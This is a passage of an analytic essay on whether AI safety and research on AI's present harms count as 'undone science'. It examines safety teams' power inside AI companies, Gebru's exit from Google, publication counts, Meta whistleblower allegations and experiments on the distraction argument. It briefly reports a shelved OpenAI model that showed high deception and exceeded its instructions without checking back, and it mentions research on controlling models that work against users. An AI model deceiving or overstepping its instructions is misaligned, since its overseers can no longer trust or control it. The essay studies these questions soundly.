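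Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work." They also described a different approach, with much more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. So the dispute was partly about which safety research was worth doing, and the managers' view prevailed. OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw possible merit in this but granted that critics had good reason for doubt. Researchers who work beside the people training a model may notice problems sooner. But once a separate team has merged into a larger department, outsiders can no longer compare its budget with a public promise.

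Most of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have been on the losing side of the argument. But Leike made the central complaint under his own name, and OpenAI's leaders did not dispute it in their reply. This happened at one company in 2023 and 2024, and AI companies seldom publish figures that would show whether safety teams do better now.

Even a safety team that is short of chips can study unreleased models, which outside evaluators need permission to do. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, concedes that insiders have "vastly more information and resources than the public does", although he is trying to persuade them to quit.

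### Publishing and speaking out

Companies can decide what their staff may reveal, and in 2024 OpenAI could also punish people who had already left. Departing employees had to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. If they criticized it in public or acknowledged that the clause existed, OpenAI could take back shares they had already earned. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that he was "genuinely embarrassed" by it and would fix it, and that OpenAI had never used it. The provision may still have discouraged open criticism. The people who spoke to Kahn stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both.

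In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, according to Verma and Tiku, in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers*. The letter lists risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to human extinction, and asks companies to accept four principles:

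- They would not make or enforce agreements that stop people from criticizing them over risks.
- They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- They would let staff raise such concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against staff who made confidential information about risks public after other routes had failed.

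TechRepublic reported that every signatory who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed debate was crucial, and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

Most of the letter concerns knowledge that companies already have, so the signatories were asking for disclosure more than for new research. One of them, Saunders (2024), who had resigned from OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that developers should share the results of safety tests. He also said he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about human-level AI by itself.

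In October 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers who, it said in a statement to CBS News, had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that all three belonged to the safety team and had allegedly given the information to an outside AI safety organization. Any company may dismiss people who leak its secrets. Whether the letter's fourth principle would have covered these three depends on what they shared and whether they had first tried to raise it internally.

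Staff have more room to state opinions. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. He added that the company was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Few industries let a senior scientist talk like this about their product. But his statement reveals little that a competitor or regulator could use, so it is weak evidence that he could publish unwelcome results from an experiment on an unreleased model.

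### Delaying a release

Safety objections can stop a product. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Anthropic says it delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more work on security.

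Each of these decisions delayed a company that was racing its rivals, so safety staff evidently have some influence, though not necessarily a veto. Jain gave the reasons for shelving the model, but that doesn't show she could have shelved it if Altman had disagreed.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. It drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several said they feared that executives would put profit first or had lost touch with how serious the risks were. These employees would have less reason to fear executives' decisions if they could halt a release themselves.

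OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. By the same reasoning, a safety team that can delay only the public release has no say over a dangerous model that colleagues are already using inside the company.

Two people who resigned in 2026 complained about the pace of work. One of them, David Robinson, had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's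 method of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson had a large part in what the company published about safety but evidently had little control over its timetable.

Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, is weaker evidence about safety staff because he worked on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, rather than on safety. According to Stanciuc, he said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about the danger.

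If Coxon is right about competition, even an executive has limited power to delay. Anthropic could hold back a model for a year, but it could not make OpenAI do the same. Altman has praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, which suggests that he sees the same difficulty. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, doesn't accept this excuse. He argues that chief executives have talked about the risk but done too little, and that safety work inside the companies sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI intended to be safe by design, and he writes that it lacks "time, and people like you." LawZero would therefore gain from the resignations he recommends, though that doesn't make him wrong.

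### Scarce skills and valuable shares

Being able to leave gives safety researchers some power, because few people can do their work and rival companies want to hire them. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI and led similar research there. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI by that August, including the co-founder John Schulman, who also went to Anthropic. A company that denies its safety researchers computing power may lose them to a competitor, a risk the refinery in Norco never faced when it ignored its neighbors. But the threat of leaving weakens as more people carry it out. After the departures of 2024, OpenAI had fewer people to insist on the research that the Superalignment team had wanted to do.

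Employees have the most power when nearly all of them agree. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board said it fired Altman because he was not consistently candid with it, and it did not cite a dispute about safety. Still, the staff overruled a board whose formal duty was to humanity rather than to investors. The employees were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have made those shares nearly worthless. But the shares may not explain the revolt, since many employees probably also trusted Altman and wanted to keep working together.

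Safety staff who own shares belong to the institution they criticize in the sense that they have a financial interest in it, but the shares give them little control. An employee with a few million dollars of stock cannot outvote the founders or the large investors. Yet her wealth rises when products ship on time, and so does the amount she can give away, as it does for donors whose money is in AI companies.

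Owning shares in an AI company does not always keep staff quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to cancel them. Shares can also make it easier to be blunt, since someone who has sold enough of them never needs a salary again.

Insiders' requests are better evidence of their independence than their financial holdings are. Hubinger's estimate seems to go against his financial interest, but some critics of the industry think that talk of extinction advertises how powerful the products are. A request to scrap a finished model is harder to explain as marketing. A safety researcher who asks only for work that improves the product could be sincere, but her request wouldn't show whether she would challenge her employer.

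### Gebru's exit from Google

The best-known conflict between an AI company and an insider involved research on AI's present harms. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper on large language models with the linguist Emily Bender and other colleagues. The published version, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), argues that these models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from huge, unexamined collections of text, and produce fluent language without understanding it. At the time, Google was building such models and using them in its search engine.

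Google and Gebru disagree about what happened next. Gebru says managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it, and would not properly explain who had objected or why. She replied that she would remove her name if Google met certain conditions, including explaining how the review had worked, and that otherwise she would arrange a date to leave. She also emailed a group of colleagues criticizing the company's treatment of women and minorities. The next day, Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

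Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks. He said it did not meet Google's standard because it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and reducing their bias. Google also said parts of her email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Members of her team answered that many papers were approved with a day's notice or less, and other researchers said reviewers normally looked for trade secrets and did not judge the references. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later apologized that her departure had led some employees to doubt their place at the company, but he did not concede that Google had fired her.

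Dean's scientific criticism may have been fair, since most papers leave out work that somebody thinks relevant. But reviewers usually ask authors to add missing references, and Google had asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The more selectively Google enforced the two-week rule, the more likely it is that managers objected to the paper's conclusions.

Gebru had the first of the four powers, because Google had hired her to study such questions, but she lost the third. The Superalignment team had more trouble with the second. Gebru's paper needed little more than reading and argument, so it appeared three months after she left, and a year after leaving she opened an independent institute with money from several foundations. A team that needs thousands of processors and an unreleased model cannot finish its experiments after leaving the company. Companies therefore have more control over this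 kind of safety research than over much of the research that criticizes them, even though they speak more favorably of the safety research.

Gebru's case is also a reason not to use pay or status to decide who is a challenger. She was a well-paid manager at one of the world's richest companies, so anyone who disqualifies Leike because of his salary and shares would have to disqualify her too.

### When an insider counts as a challenger

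Hess's account of movements allows them to include people from industry, and scientists in other fields have campaigned against the institutions that employed them. Working at an AI company therefore doesn't settle whether someone can be a champion of undone science. The most important condition is the fifth one set out earlier, that the champions cannot get enough of the research done by their own decision. The same person can meet this condition for one request but not for another.

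| Insider | Request | Who could grant it | Challenger on this request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment researchers, 2023–24 | The promised computing power | OpenAI's senior managers | Yes |
| A safety team with all the resources it wants | The study it is already running | The team | No |
| A chief executive | More safety research at the same company | The chief executive | No, unless the board or investors refuse |
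| A chief executive | A slower pace at every company | Rivals and governments | Yes, but the request is not for research |
| Gebru, 2020 | Permission to publish a finished paper | Google's managers | Yes, but the research was already done |

Research is not undone science just because a challenger asked for it. The Superalignment team's work comes closest, since OpenAI's managers had the chips and chose to use them for something else. The managers could reply that they had a better research plan, and their refusal alone doesn't show that they were wrong. The case is stronger because OpenAI had already judged the work important and incomplete. It had said publicly that nobody knew how to control superintelligent AI, and had named the resources it thought the problem deserved.

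Employees also can't satisfy the second condition alone, because it requires some of the people asking for the research to have no commercial stake in its results. Non-profits and academics without shares must want it too, as many do for research on controlling advanced AI. Staff who accept Bengio's invitation and sell their shares would join that group, but when they left they would lose access to the unreleased models that let them do research others would find hard to do.

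## The claim that research on present harms is the truly undone science

Some critics of AI safety agree that companies leave important research undone, but they mean research on the harms AI already causes. If they are right, the term "undone science", which AI safety's supporters apply to their own field, fits research on present harms better.

### The critics' case

After leaving Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In a 2024 paper featured on DAIR's website, she and the philosopher Émile Torres criticize the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They trace the race to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They also argue that the race produces systems that harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while its supporters use talk of "safety" to avoid accountability. The claim about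 harm doesn't depend on the history and is more relevant here.

According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can make a system safe if its uses are undefined. If they are right, safety research on AGI is impossible, while research on a system with a defined use, such as ranking job applicants, is possible but undone. But people already use chatbots for homework, legal advice and company, and developers defined none of these uses in advance. By the same argument, much research on chatbots' present harms would also be impossible.

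The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argued in *Confronting Tech Power* (2023) that companies should have to show that their AI does no harm, instead of leaving the public and regulators to discover each harm afterwards. Greenpeace made a similar demand about chlorine.

In the language of undone science, the critics' case runs as follows:

1. The people AI already harms are often marginalized and have little say over research.
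2. Findings about those harms threaten the revenue of AI companies.
3. The companies hold the data that outside researchers need.
4. So research on present harms goes undone for the reasons the concept was meant to explain, while AI safety has rich donors and friends inside the companies.

Many present harms do fall on people with little influence. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes a model that helps officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The model draws on records of public services, so it has more data on families who rely on those services than on families who pay for private help. Eubanks argues that it treats being poor as a sign of being a bad parent. But AI also harms influential groups, such as the newspapers and record companies that accuse developers of copying their work.

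The people who ask for research on present harms are often not the people harmed. Many are professors or run foundations. This doesn't disqualify their request, just as a surgeon's wealth doesn't disqualify her campaign against a disease of the poor.

How much a finding threatens revenue depends on what it would take to fix the problem. If a model ranks women's job applications too low, its developer can often adjust it and advertise the improvement. But the developer of a chatbot that makes lonely people dependent on it may have to encourage its most frequent users to use it less. If companies avoid research that threatens revenue, as the critics claim, we should expect them to be more willing to study bias than dependence.

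However, the arguments about revenue and data also apply to AI safety. Research that persuaded a government to stop the next model would cost a company far more than most studies of bias would, and researchers who work on control need access to unreleased models. Only the first premise clearly supports the claim that research on present harms is more undone than AI safety research.

The critics' premises also don't cover two conditions for undone science, that the question be open and that the answer benefit people beyond the champions. The benefit is easy to show. An audit of hiring software helps applicants who have never heard of the auditors, and it would be useful even if it found no discrimination. Whether the question is open varies by topic, so the amount of existing research matters.

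### What companies have published

In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) measured how much companies publish on "responsible AI", their term for research on AI's ethical and social implications. They collected peer-reviewed papers published from 2010 to 2022 by 1,771 firms with at least one American AI patent and by 100 leading universities. They then trained a classifier on papers from three responsible AI conferences and used it to sort nearly 6 million papers. When they checked 500 of its decisions by hand, 92.4% were right.

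Of the 519 firms that had published AI research, only 34.5% had published a paper on responsible AI. The 100 firms with the most AI papers devoted a smaller share of their output to responsible AI than the universities did, although IBM, Google and Microsoft published such work at rates comparable to elite universities. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of papers with a company author rose from 29% to 37% at ten general AI conferences but stayed between about 20% and 23% at the three responsible-AI conferences.

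A minority of companies nevertheless had a lot of influence. Half of the 50 most-cited papers at the responsible-AI conferences had an author from industry, and six had only industry authors. Papers written only by company researchers concentrated on technical subjects, such as explaining a model's decisions and making its predictions fair. They mentioned human rights and the environment less often than university papers did. Some AI ethicists complain that company money has also drawn universities towards problems with a technical fix and away from asking whether a system should exist.

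Ahmed and colleagues also looked for signs that companies use responsible-AI research in their products. American patents cited 88 responsible-AI papers with a company author, compared with 7,532 of the companies' other AI papers. This is rather weak evidence of neglect, because there were far fewer responsible-AI papers to cite, and a study showing that a product should not be sold gives an inventor nothing to patent. Companies can also apply the research in other ways, as IBM did with a free toolkit of more than 70 fairness measures.

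The figures also end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and "responsible AI" includes some safety research, since Ahmed and colleagues give Anthropic's interpretability work as an example. So the study shows that most firms published little about the effects of their AI, but it can't show that they preferred AI safety.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 studies. Academics took part in 87% of them, and company researchers in about 20%. Most relied on interviews and workshops with practitioners, and few used observation or experiments. Researchers therefore know a fair amount about what companies' staff say they do, but less about what they actually do.

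### Generative AI in use

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, studied a smaller group of institutions over a more recent period. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, a broad category that included bias, privacy and misinformation. The model then assigned each paper to one of eight topics.

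For most comparisons, Strauss and colleagues weighted papers by authorship, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Company research concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluating models, mostly before release. By two rough estimates, only 15% to 35% of the testing papers dealt in any depth with systems in use.

Strauss and colleagues conclude that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias in generative AI. "Only" may be slightly too strong, because their charts give no figures for small categories, so a company could have published a few such papers. The conclusion also seems to conflict with Ahmed and colleagues' finding that bias and fairness were among companies' favorite topics. But Ahmed and colleagues covered every kind of AI at a much larger set of firms, and their data end earlier. Both findings could be true if the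 leading companies' interest in bias faded, or never extended to generative models.

The study found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, persuasion, misinformation and copyright. These are shares of all the papers on generative AI, including those about making models faster or more accurate, so they don't show how much of the companies' safety research dealt with these topics.

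The figures also come from a keyword search of titles and abstracts. For medicine, the terms were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", which could miss a study of the advice chatbots give to patients. For finance, the word "financial" was enough for a match, and only 18% of the papers found that way were about safety. The study's percentages imply that roughly 110 of the 284 papers found by keyword were safety research. After weighting, that would be about 16% of all safety papers, which is modest but much less alarming than 4%.

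Some topics do seem to have almost no research. The search found six company papers and 16 university papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behavior, and none covered addiction or users' relationships with chatbots. Companies published eight papers on misinformation, against 53 from universities. Only four papers in the collection addressed the filters and moderation that companies put around a model. The search may have missed some relevant work because it had no term for companionship or emotional dependence, but these are still very small numbers for eleven large institutions over five years.

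Such research is feasible when a company cooperates. In March 2025, just as the study's period ended, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week randomized trial with nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users, along with an automated analysis of millions of conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The trial could not show that heavy use caused the loneliness, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot. A longer trial that varied their time could test whether it does.

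### Access to company data

Outsiders can study some harms without a company's help. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru ran 1,270 photographs through three companies' systems for identifying gender. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The companies later narrowed the gap. Like the bucket in Norco, the method was cheap and produced numbers that were hard to dismiss.

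No bucket can collect what millions of people say to a chatbot in private, or how they change over a year of using it. Strauss and colleagues list what the companies have and outsiders lack:

- records of users' conversations
- reports of safety incidents
- the data and methods used to shape a model's behavior
- results of internal tests

When companies share data with academics, they often restrict its use and require approval before publication. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) say that as companies become more secretive about the leading models, academics find it harder to examine them or reproduce results that depend on them. They think universities should stop trying to match companies' laboratories and concentrate on judging and checking research, but checking a company's research also requires access to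 its data.

Companies have a financial motive for secrecy, since detailed records could help someone sue them for discrimination or manipulation. They also have a legitimate reason to protect users' privacy, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. Strauss and colleagues propose several levels of access. Approved academics would see limited samples with privacy protections, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies that shared data in good faith would get some protection from lawsuits, as banks do when they report suspicious transactions.

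European law already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers data for studying certain risks, though legislators did not write that law with chatbots in mind. If AI companies had to share their records in the same way, researchers could do much of the missing research with existing methods, because the companies already collect the data.

Strauss and colleagues' project campaigns for companies to disclose more, and one of its funders is the Omidyar Network, a foundation that supports critics of big technology companies. Their counts may lean towards finding a gap, but their description of who holds the data is hard to dispute.

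### The allegations against Meta

The most detailed evidence of a company suppressing research on harm concerns Meta. In September 2025, six current and former researchers alleged that the company had buried findings about child safety in virtual reality. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, told a US Senate subcommittee that Meta tightened its control over research after 2021, when former employee Frances Haugen disclosed research on teenagers' mental health (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). He said that researchers on sensitive subjects then needed lawyers' approval for plans, data and reports, and that Meta could halt a study it considered too risky.

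In one of Sattizahn's studies, 44% of virtual-reality users reported some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. Afterwards, he said, Meta removed questions about psychological harm from his research because it thought the answers were too risky to know. He also said Meta told him to erase evidence that adults or other users had demanded sex acts and nude photos from underage children in Germany. A letter from Senator Blackburn's office cites another whistleblower exhibit, which describes topics such as bullying, grooming and body image as "going un-researched".

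Meta's spokeswoman, Dani Lever, called these accounts a "predetermined and false narrative" based on selected examples, according to Inquirer's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). She also said that Meta had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division, as techyes' *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality* reports. That number suggests that Meta didn't ban such research outright, but it doesn't show which questions the lawyers allowed. In written answers to the Senate, Sattizahn called Meta's response "dishonest, at best".

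*Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) describes Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen asked some people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a week. According to the filings, these people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filings allege that Meta then stopped the work and blamed the results on the "existing media narrative" about the company, although its own staff considered them valid.

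Meta told Horwitz that it stopped the study because the method was flawed. The objection has some merit, because people who give up Facebook know they have, and those who have read that it makes people miserable may say they feel better because they expect to. But Meta could have designed a better study if it had wanted the answer. At the time of Horwitz's report, the documents were not public, and Meta opposed releasing them.

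In August 2026, lawyers for 29 states accused Meta at trial of covering up research on whether Instagram was addictive for teenagers (Kerr, 2026, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*). Meta ended the trial that month by agreeing to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures (PBS News, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The agreement settled claims by 47 states but didn't decide whether the accusations were true.

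If the allegations are true, they describe two different problems. Project Mercury had produced an answer, so the public needed Meta to disclose it. The questions Meta allegedly removed from Sattizahn's surveys were never answered, even in secret, so they are much closer to undone science. They also meet Hess's stricter test, because the company that controlled the research tried to prevent it.

These cases are only indirect evidence about AI. The software that chooses what teenagers see on Instagram is a form of AI, but most of the harm Sattizahn described in virtual reality came from other users. Still, Meta makes chatbots, and if it feared records of harm from its other products, it would have similar reasons to fear them from chatbots.

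### Cuts by the US government

Governments can stop this research too. In April 2025, the US National Science Foundation, a major funder of American computer science, said it was ending grants that no longer matched its priorities, such as those for work on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion. The agency cancelled more than a thousand grants that spring, although courts later ordered it to restore some. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the national standards agency to delete references to both subjects from its guide to managing AI risks.

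Funders rarely say so openly which questions they no longer want studied, so this is strong evidence that some research on present harms went undone because of the priorities of powerful people. But it isn't evidence that the government preferred AI safety, since *Wired* reported in March 2025 that the standards agency had removed "AI safety" from its instructions to outside partners, along with "responsible AI" and "AI fairness".

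### How much research on present harms exists

Counts of papers don't support the idea that scientists as a whole neglect present harms. *Responsible AI* (2024) found 17,799 articles on the subject since 2015. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found almost equal numbers of papers on AI ethics and AI safety.

They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They listed 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, kept papers that matched at least one, and had a language model discard those that weren't about either subject, which left 6,442. They then scored each paper by dividing its safety matches by its total matches, so scores ranged from 0 for papers with only ethics keywords to 1 for papers with only safety keywords.

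| Type of paper | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only ethics keywords | 2,959 | 45.9% |
| Only safety keywords | 2,874 | 44.6% |
| Both | 609 | 9.5% |

The near tie depends heavily on the choice of conferences. Nine of the twelve cover machine learning or language processing in general, but two, FAccT and AIES, specialize in ethics and related subjects, and one covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. Ahmed and colleagues counted 851 papers at FAccT, AIES and a smaller conference from 2018 to 2022 alone, so FAccT and AIES could easily have supplied a third of the ethics papers. Without those two conferences, safety would probably be well ahead.

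These conferences belong in a count of how much research exists, but including them would be misleading in a measure of what machine-learning researchers in general choose to study. Ethics researchers built their own conferences, which protects their work from changes of fashion elsewhere but may also make that work easier for other researchers to ignore.

Safety papers were rare at the main conferences in 2020 and common by 2025, so the equal six-year totals probably mean that ethics led in the early years and safety led later. The 2025 data leave out ICML and NeurIPS, two large conferences that would probably have increased safety's lead that year.

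Roytburg and Miller also examined who writes papers with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were between people in the same group. 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. This concentration mostly reflects the way a few prolific authors connect any scientific network, since the figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels at random. More importantly, the two fields share few researchers, so hiring more people in one does little to fill gaps in the other.

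### Wealthy champions on this side

Research on present harms has rich supporters too. In 2025, the MacArthur Foundation announced that ten American foundations had launched Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. The ten include the Ford, Mellon and Packard foundations and the Omidyar Network. Their priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security. Under security, they include automated credit decisions and the safety of driverless cars.

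The pledge averages $100 million a year, less than a fifth of what donors gave to AI safety in 2025. Much of it won't pay for research. The first $18 million in grants, which the MacArthur Foundation announced in May 2026, supports public education about AI, journalism, community groups and advice for institutions, as well as policy research. However, universities, public agencies and the same foundations also fund research on present harms outside this pledge.

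If having rich supporters disqualified AI safety as undone science, Humanity AI's support would disqualify research on present harms too. The contrast between the two fields is fairer when it concerns conflicts of interest. A foundation that grew out of an old computer or auction business has less reason to protect AI companies than a donor whose fortune consists of shares in them, although most large endowments probably own some technology stocks. The Packard Foundation supports both Humanity AI and METR, which suggests that at least one donor doesn't think it has to choose between the two fields.

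### Whether both can be undone

The evidence shows much larger differences within present-harms research and within AI safety research than between the two fields. It therefore doesn't support calling present-harms research "truly undone" if that means the whole field is undone and AI safety research is not.

| Topic | Published research | Main obstacle | Undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring bias in models | A leading topic at companies and universities up to 2022 | Few, since outsiders can test many products | Mostly not |
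| Chatbots' long-term effects on users | 22 papers on persuasion and related behavior in Strauss and colleagues' sample | Companies hold the conversations and could lose revenue | Yes |
| Harm from AI in hospitals and finance | About 107 papers in the same sample, most not about safety | Companies and their customers hold the records | Probably |
| Interpretability | 657 papers in the three-conference count | Few, since researchers can study openly available models | Mostly not |
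| Control of models that may work against their users | 9 papers in the three-conference count | Companies hold the strongest models and the computing power | Yes |

Research on present harms is mostly not undone science, but it isn't finished. Researchers have many ways to measure bias in a model's answers. These don't measure what happens when a tired manager uses the model to choose among 300 applicants. The manager might ignore a biased model's advice, which would limit the damage, or do a lot of damage by consulting a fair model only about women. Researchers would need the employer's records to find out, and employers can be as reluctant to share data as AI companies are.

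AI safety and research on present harms can both have undone parts, because companies mostly do capabilities research instead. For instance, a company that designs a chatbot to keep people talking has little incentive to study whether they talk to it too much.

"Truly" could also mean that research on present harms is the clearer case of undone science. The critics have a good argument for this when the research concerns the effects of systems already in use. Many of the people asking for this research own no AI shares, while some of AI safety's most important supporters do. The allegations against Meta, if true, show a company preventing research on particular questions, whereas OpenAI's refusal to give its Superalignment team computing power may have reflected a different view of which safety research was useful. Research on present harms is also more certain to be feasible than work on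 systems nobody has built, because the data already exist.

The argument is much weaker for research on present harms as a whole. Bias in models is no longer ignored, and a critic who cites it as undone science makes the same mistake as an AI safety advocate who cites interpretability. The clearest gaps in both fields are in research that needs something only the AI companies have. Strauss and colleagues point out that records of AI in use could reveal early signs of catastrophic misuse as well as bias and addictive design, so some of the same disclosures would help both groups of researchers.

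## Whether AI safety takes money and attention from present harms

Research on present harms could go undone even if nobody had ever worried about AI killing everyone. If the allegations against Meta are true, the company dropped survey questions to protect itself. The US government cancelled grants because it disliked their subjects. Neither reason involves AI safety. A critic who blames AI safety for a gap in research therefore has to show that more of that research would exist without AI safety.

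### Four claims in one argument

The distraction argument is that concern with catastrophic AI risk takes money, people or attention from the harms AI already does. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay written in reply, quotes and disputes that line.

The argument combines four claims about cause and effect, which need different evidence.

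| What AI safety allegedly takes | Evidence that would support the claim |
|---|---|
| Public attention | People worry less about present harms, or news outlets cover them less, when they hear more about catastrophe |
| Research money | Donors, governments or companies paid for AI safety with money they would have spent on present-harms research |
| Researchers' careers | People who would have studied present harms study catastrophic risk instead |
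| Policymakers' time | A law or public body neglects present harms because officials were busy with catastrophic risk |

All of this evidence involves a comparison with a world without AI safety, which nobody can observe. If funding for research on present harms doubled but would have tripled without AI safety, AI safety would still have taken money from that research.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from articles and interviews. In their version, talk of human extinction draws effort away from present harms because it increases investment in AI, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet.

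Swoboda and colleagues found little support for any of these steps. For example, the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their industries by playing down risks. But they concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about discrimination may think it urgent to remove bias from training data, while someone worried about extinction may think it useless.

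Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, so he is not neutral. A bigger weakness is that much of the evidence he and his coauthors present shows only that interest in present harms held steady or grew. That makes a large distraction less likely but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

### Public attention

The claim about the public is the easiest to test by experiment. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

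Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group saw five about its immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes (Studies 1 and 3), and how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have (Studies 2 and 3).

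The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read about existential risk. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* (Study 1) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* (Study 1) | +0.12 |
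| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

The drop of 0.42 points is the only result that suggests distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051) and did not reappear in the larger Study 3. In every group of that study, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Reading about extinction made them more worried about it, but did not make them consistently less worried about anything else.

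However, participants could give both kinds of harm high ratings, while an editor with one free slot on the front page has to choose between stories. Hoes and Gilardi chose the headlines themselves, so they could not test whether stories about extinction replace stories about bias. They also measured the effect of a few headlines in one sitting, which may differ from the effect of years of coverage.

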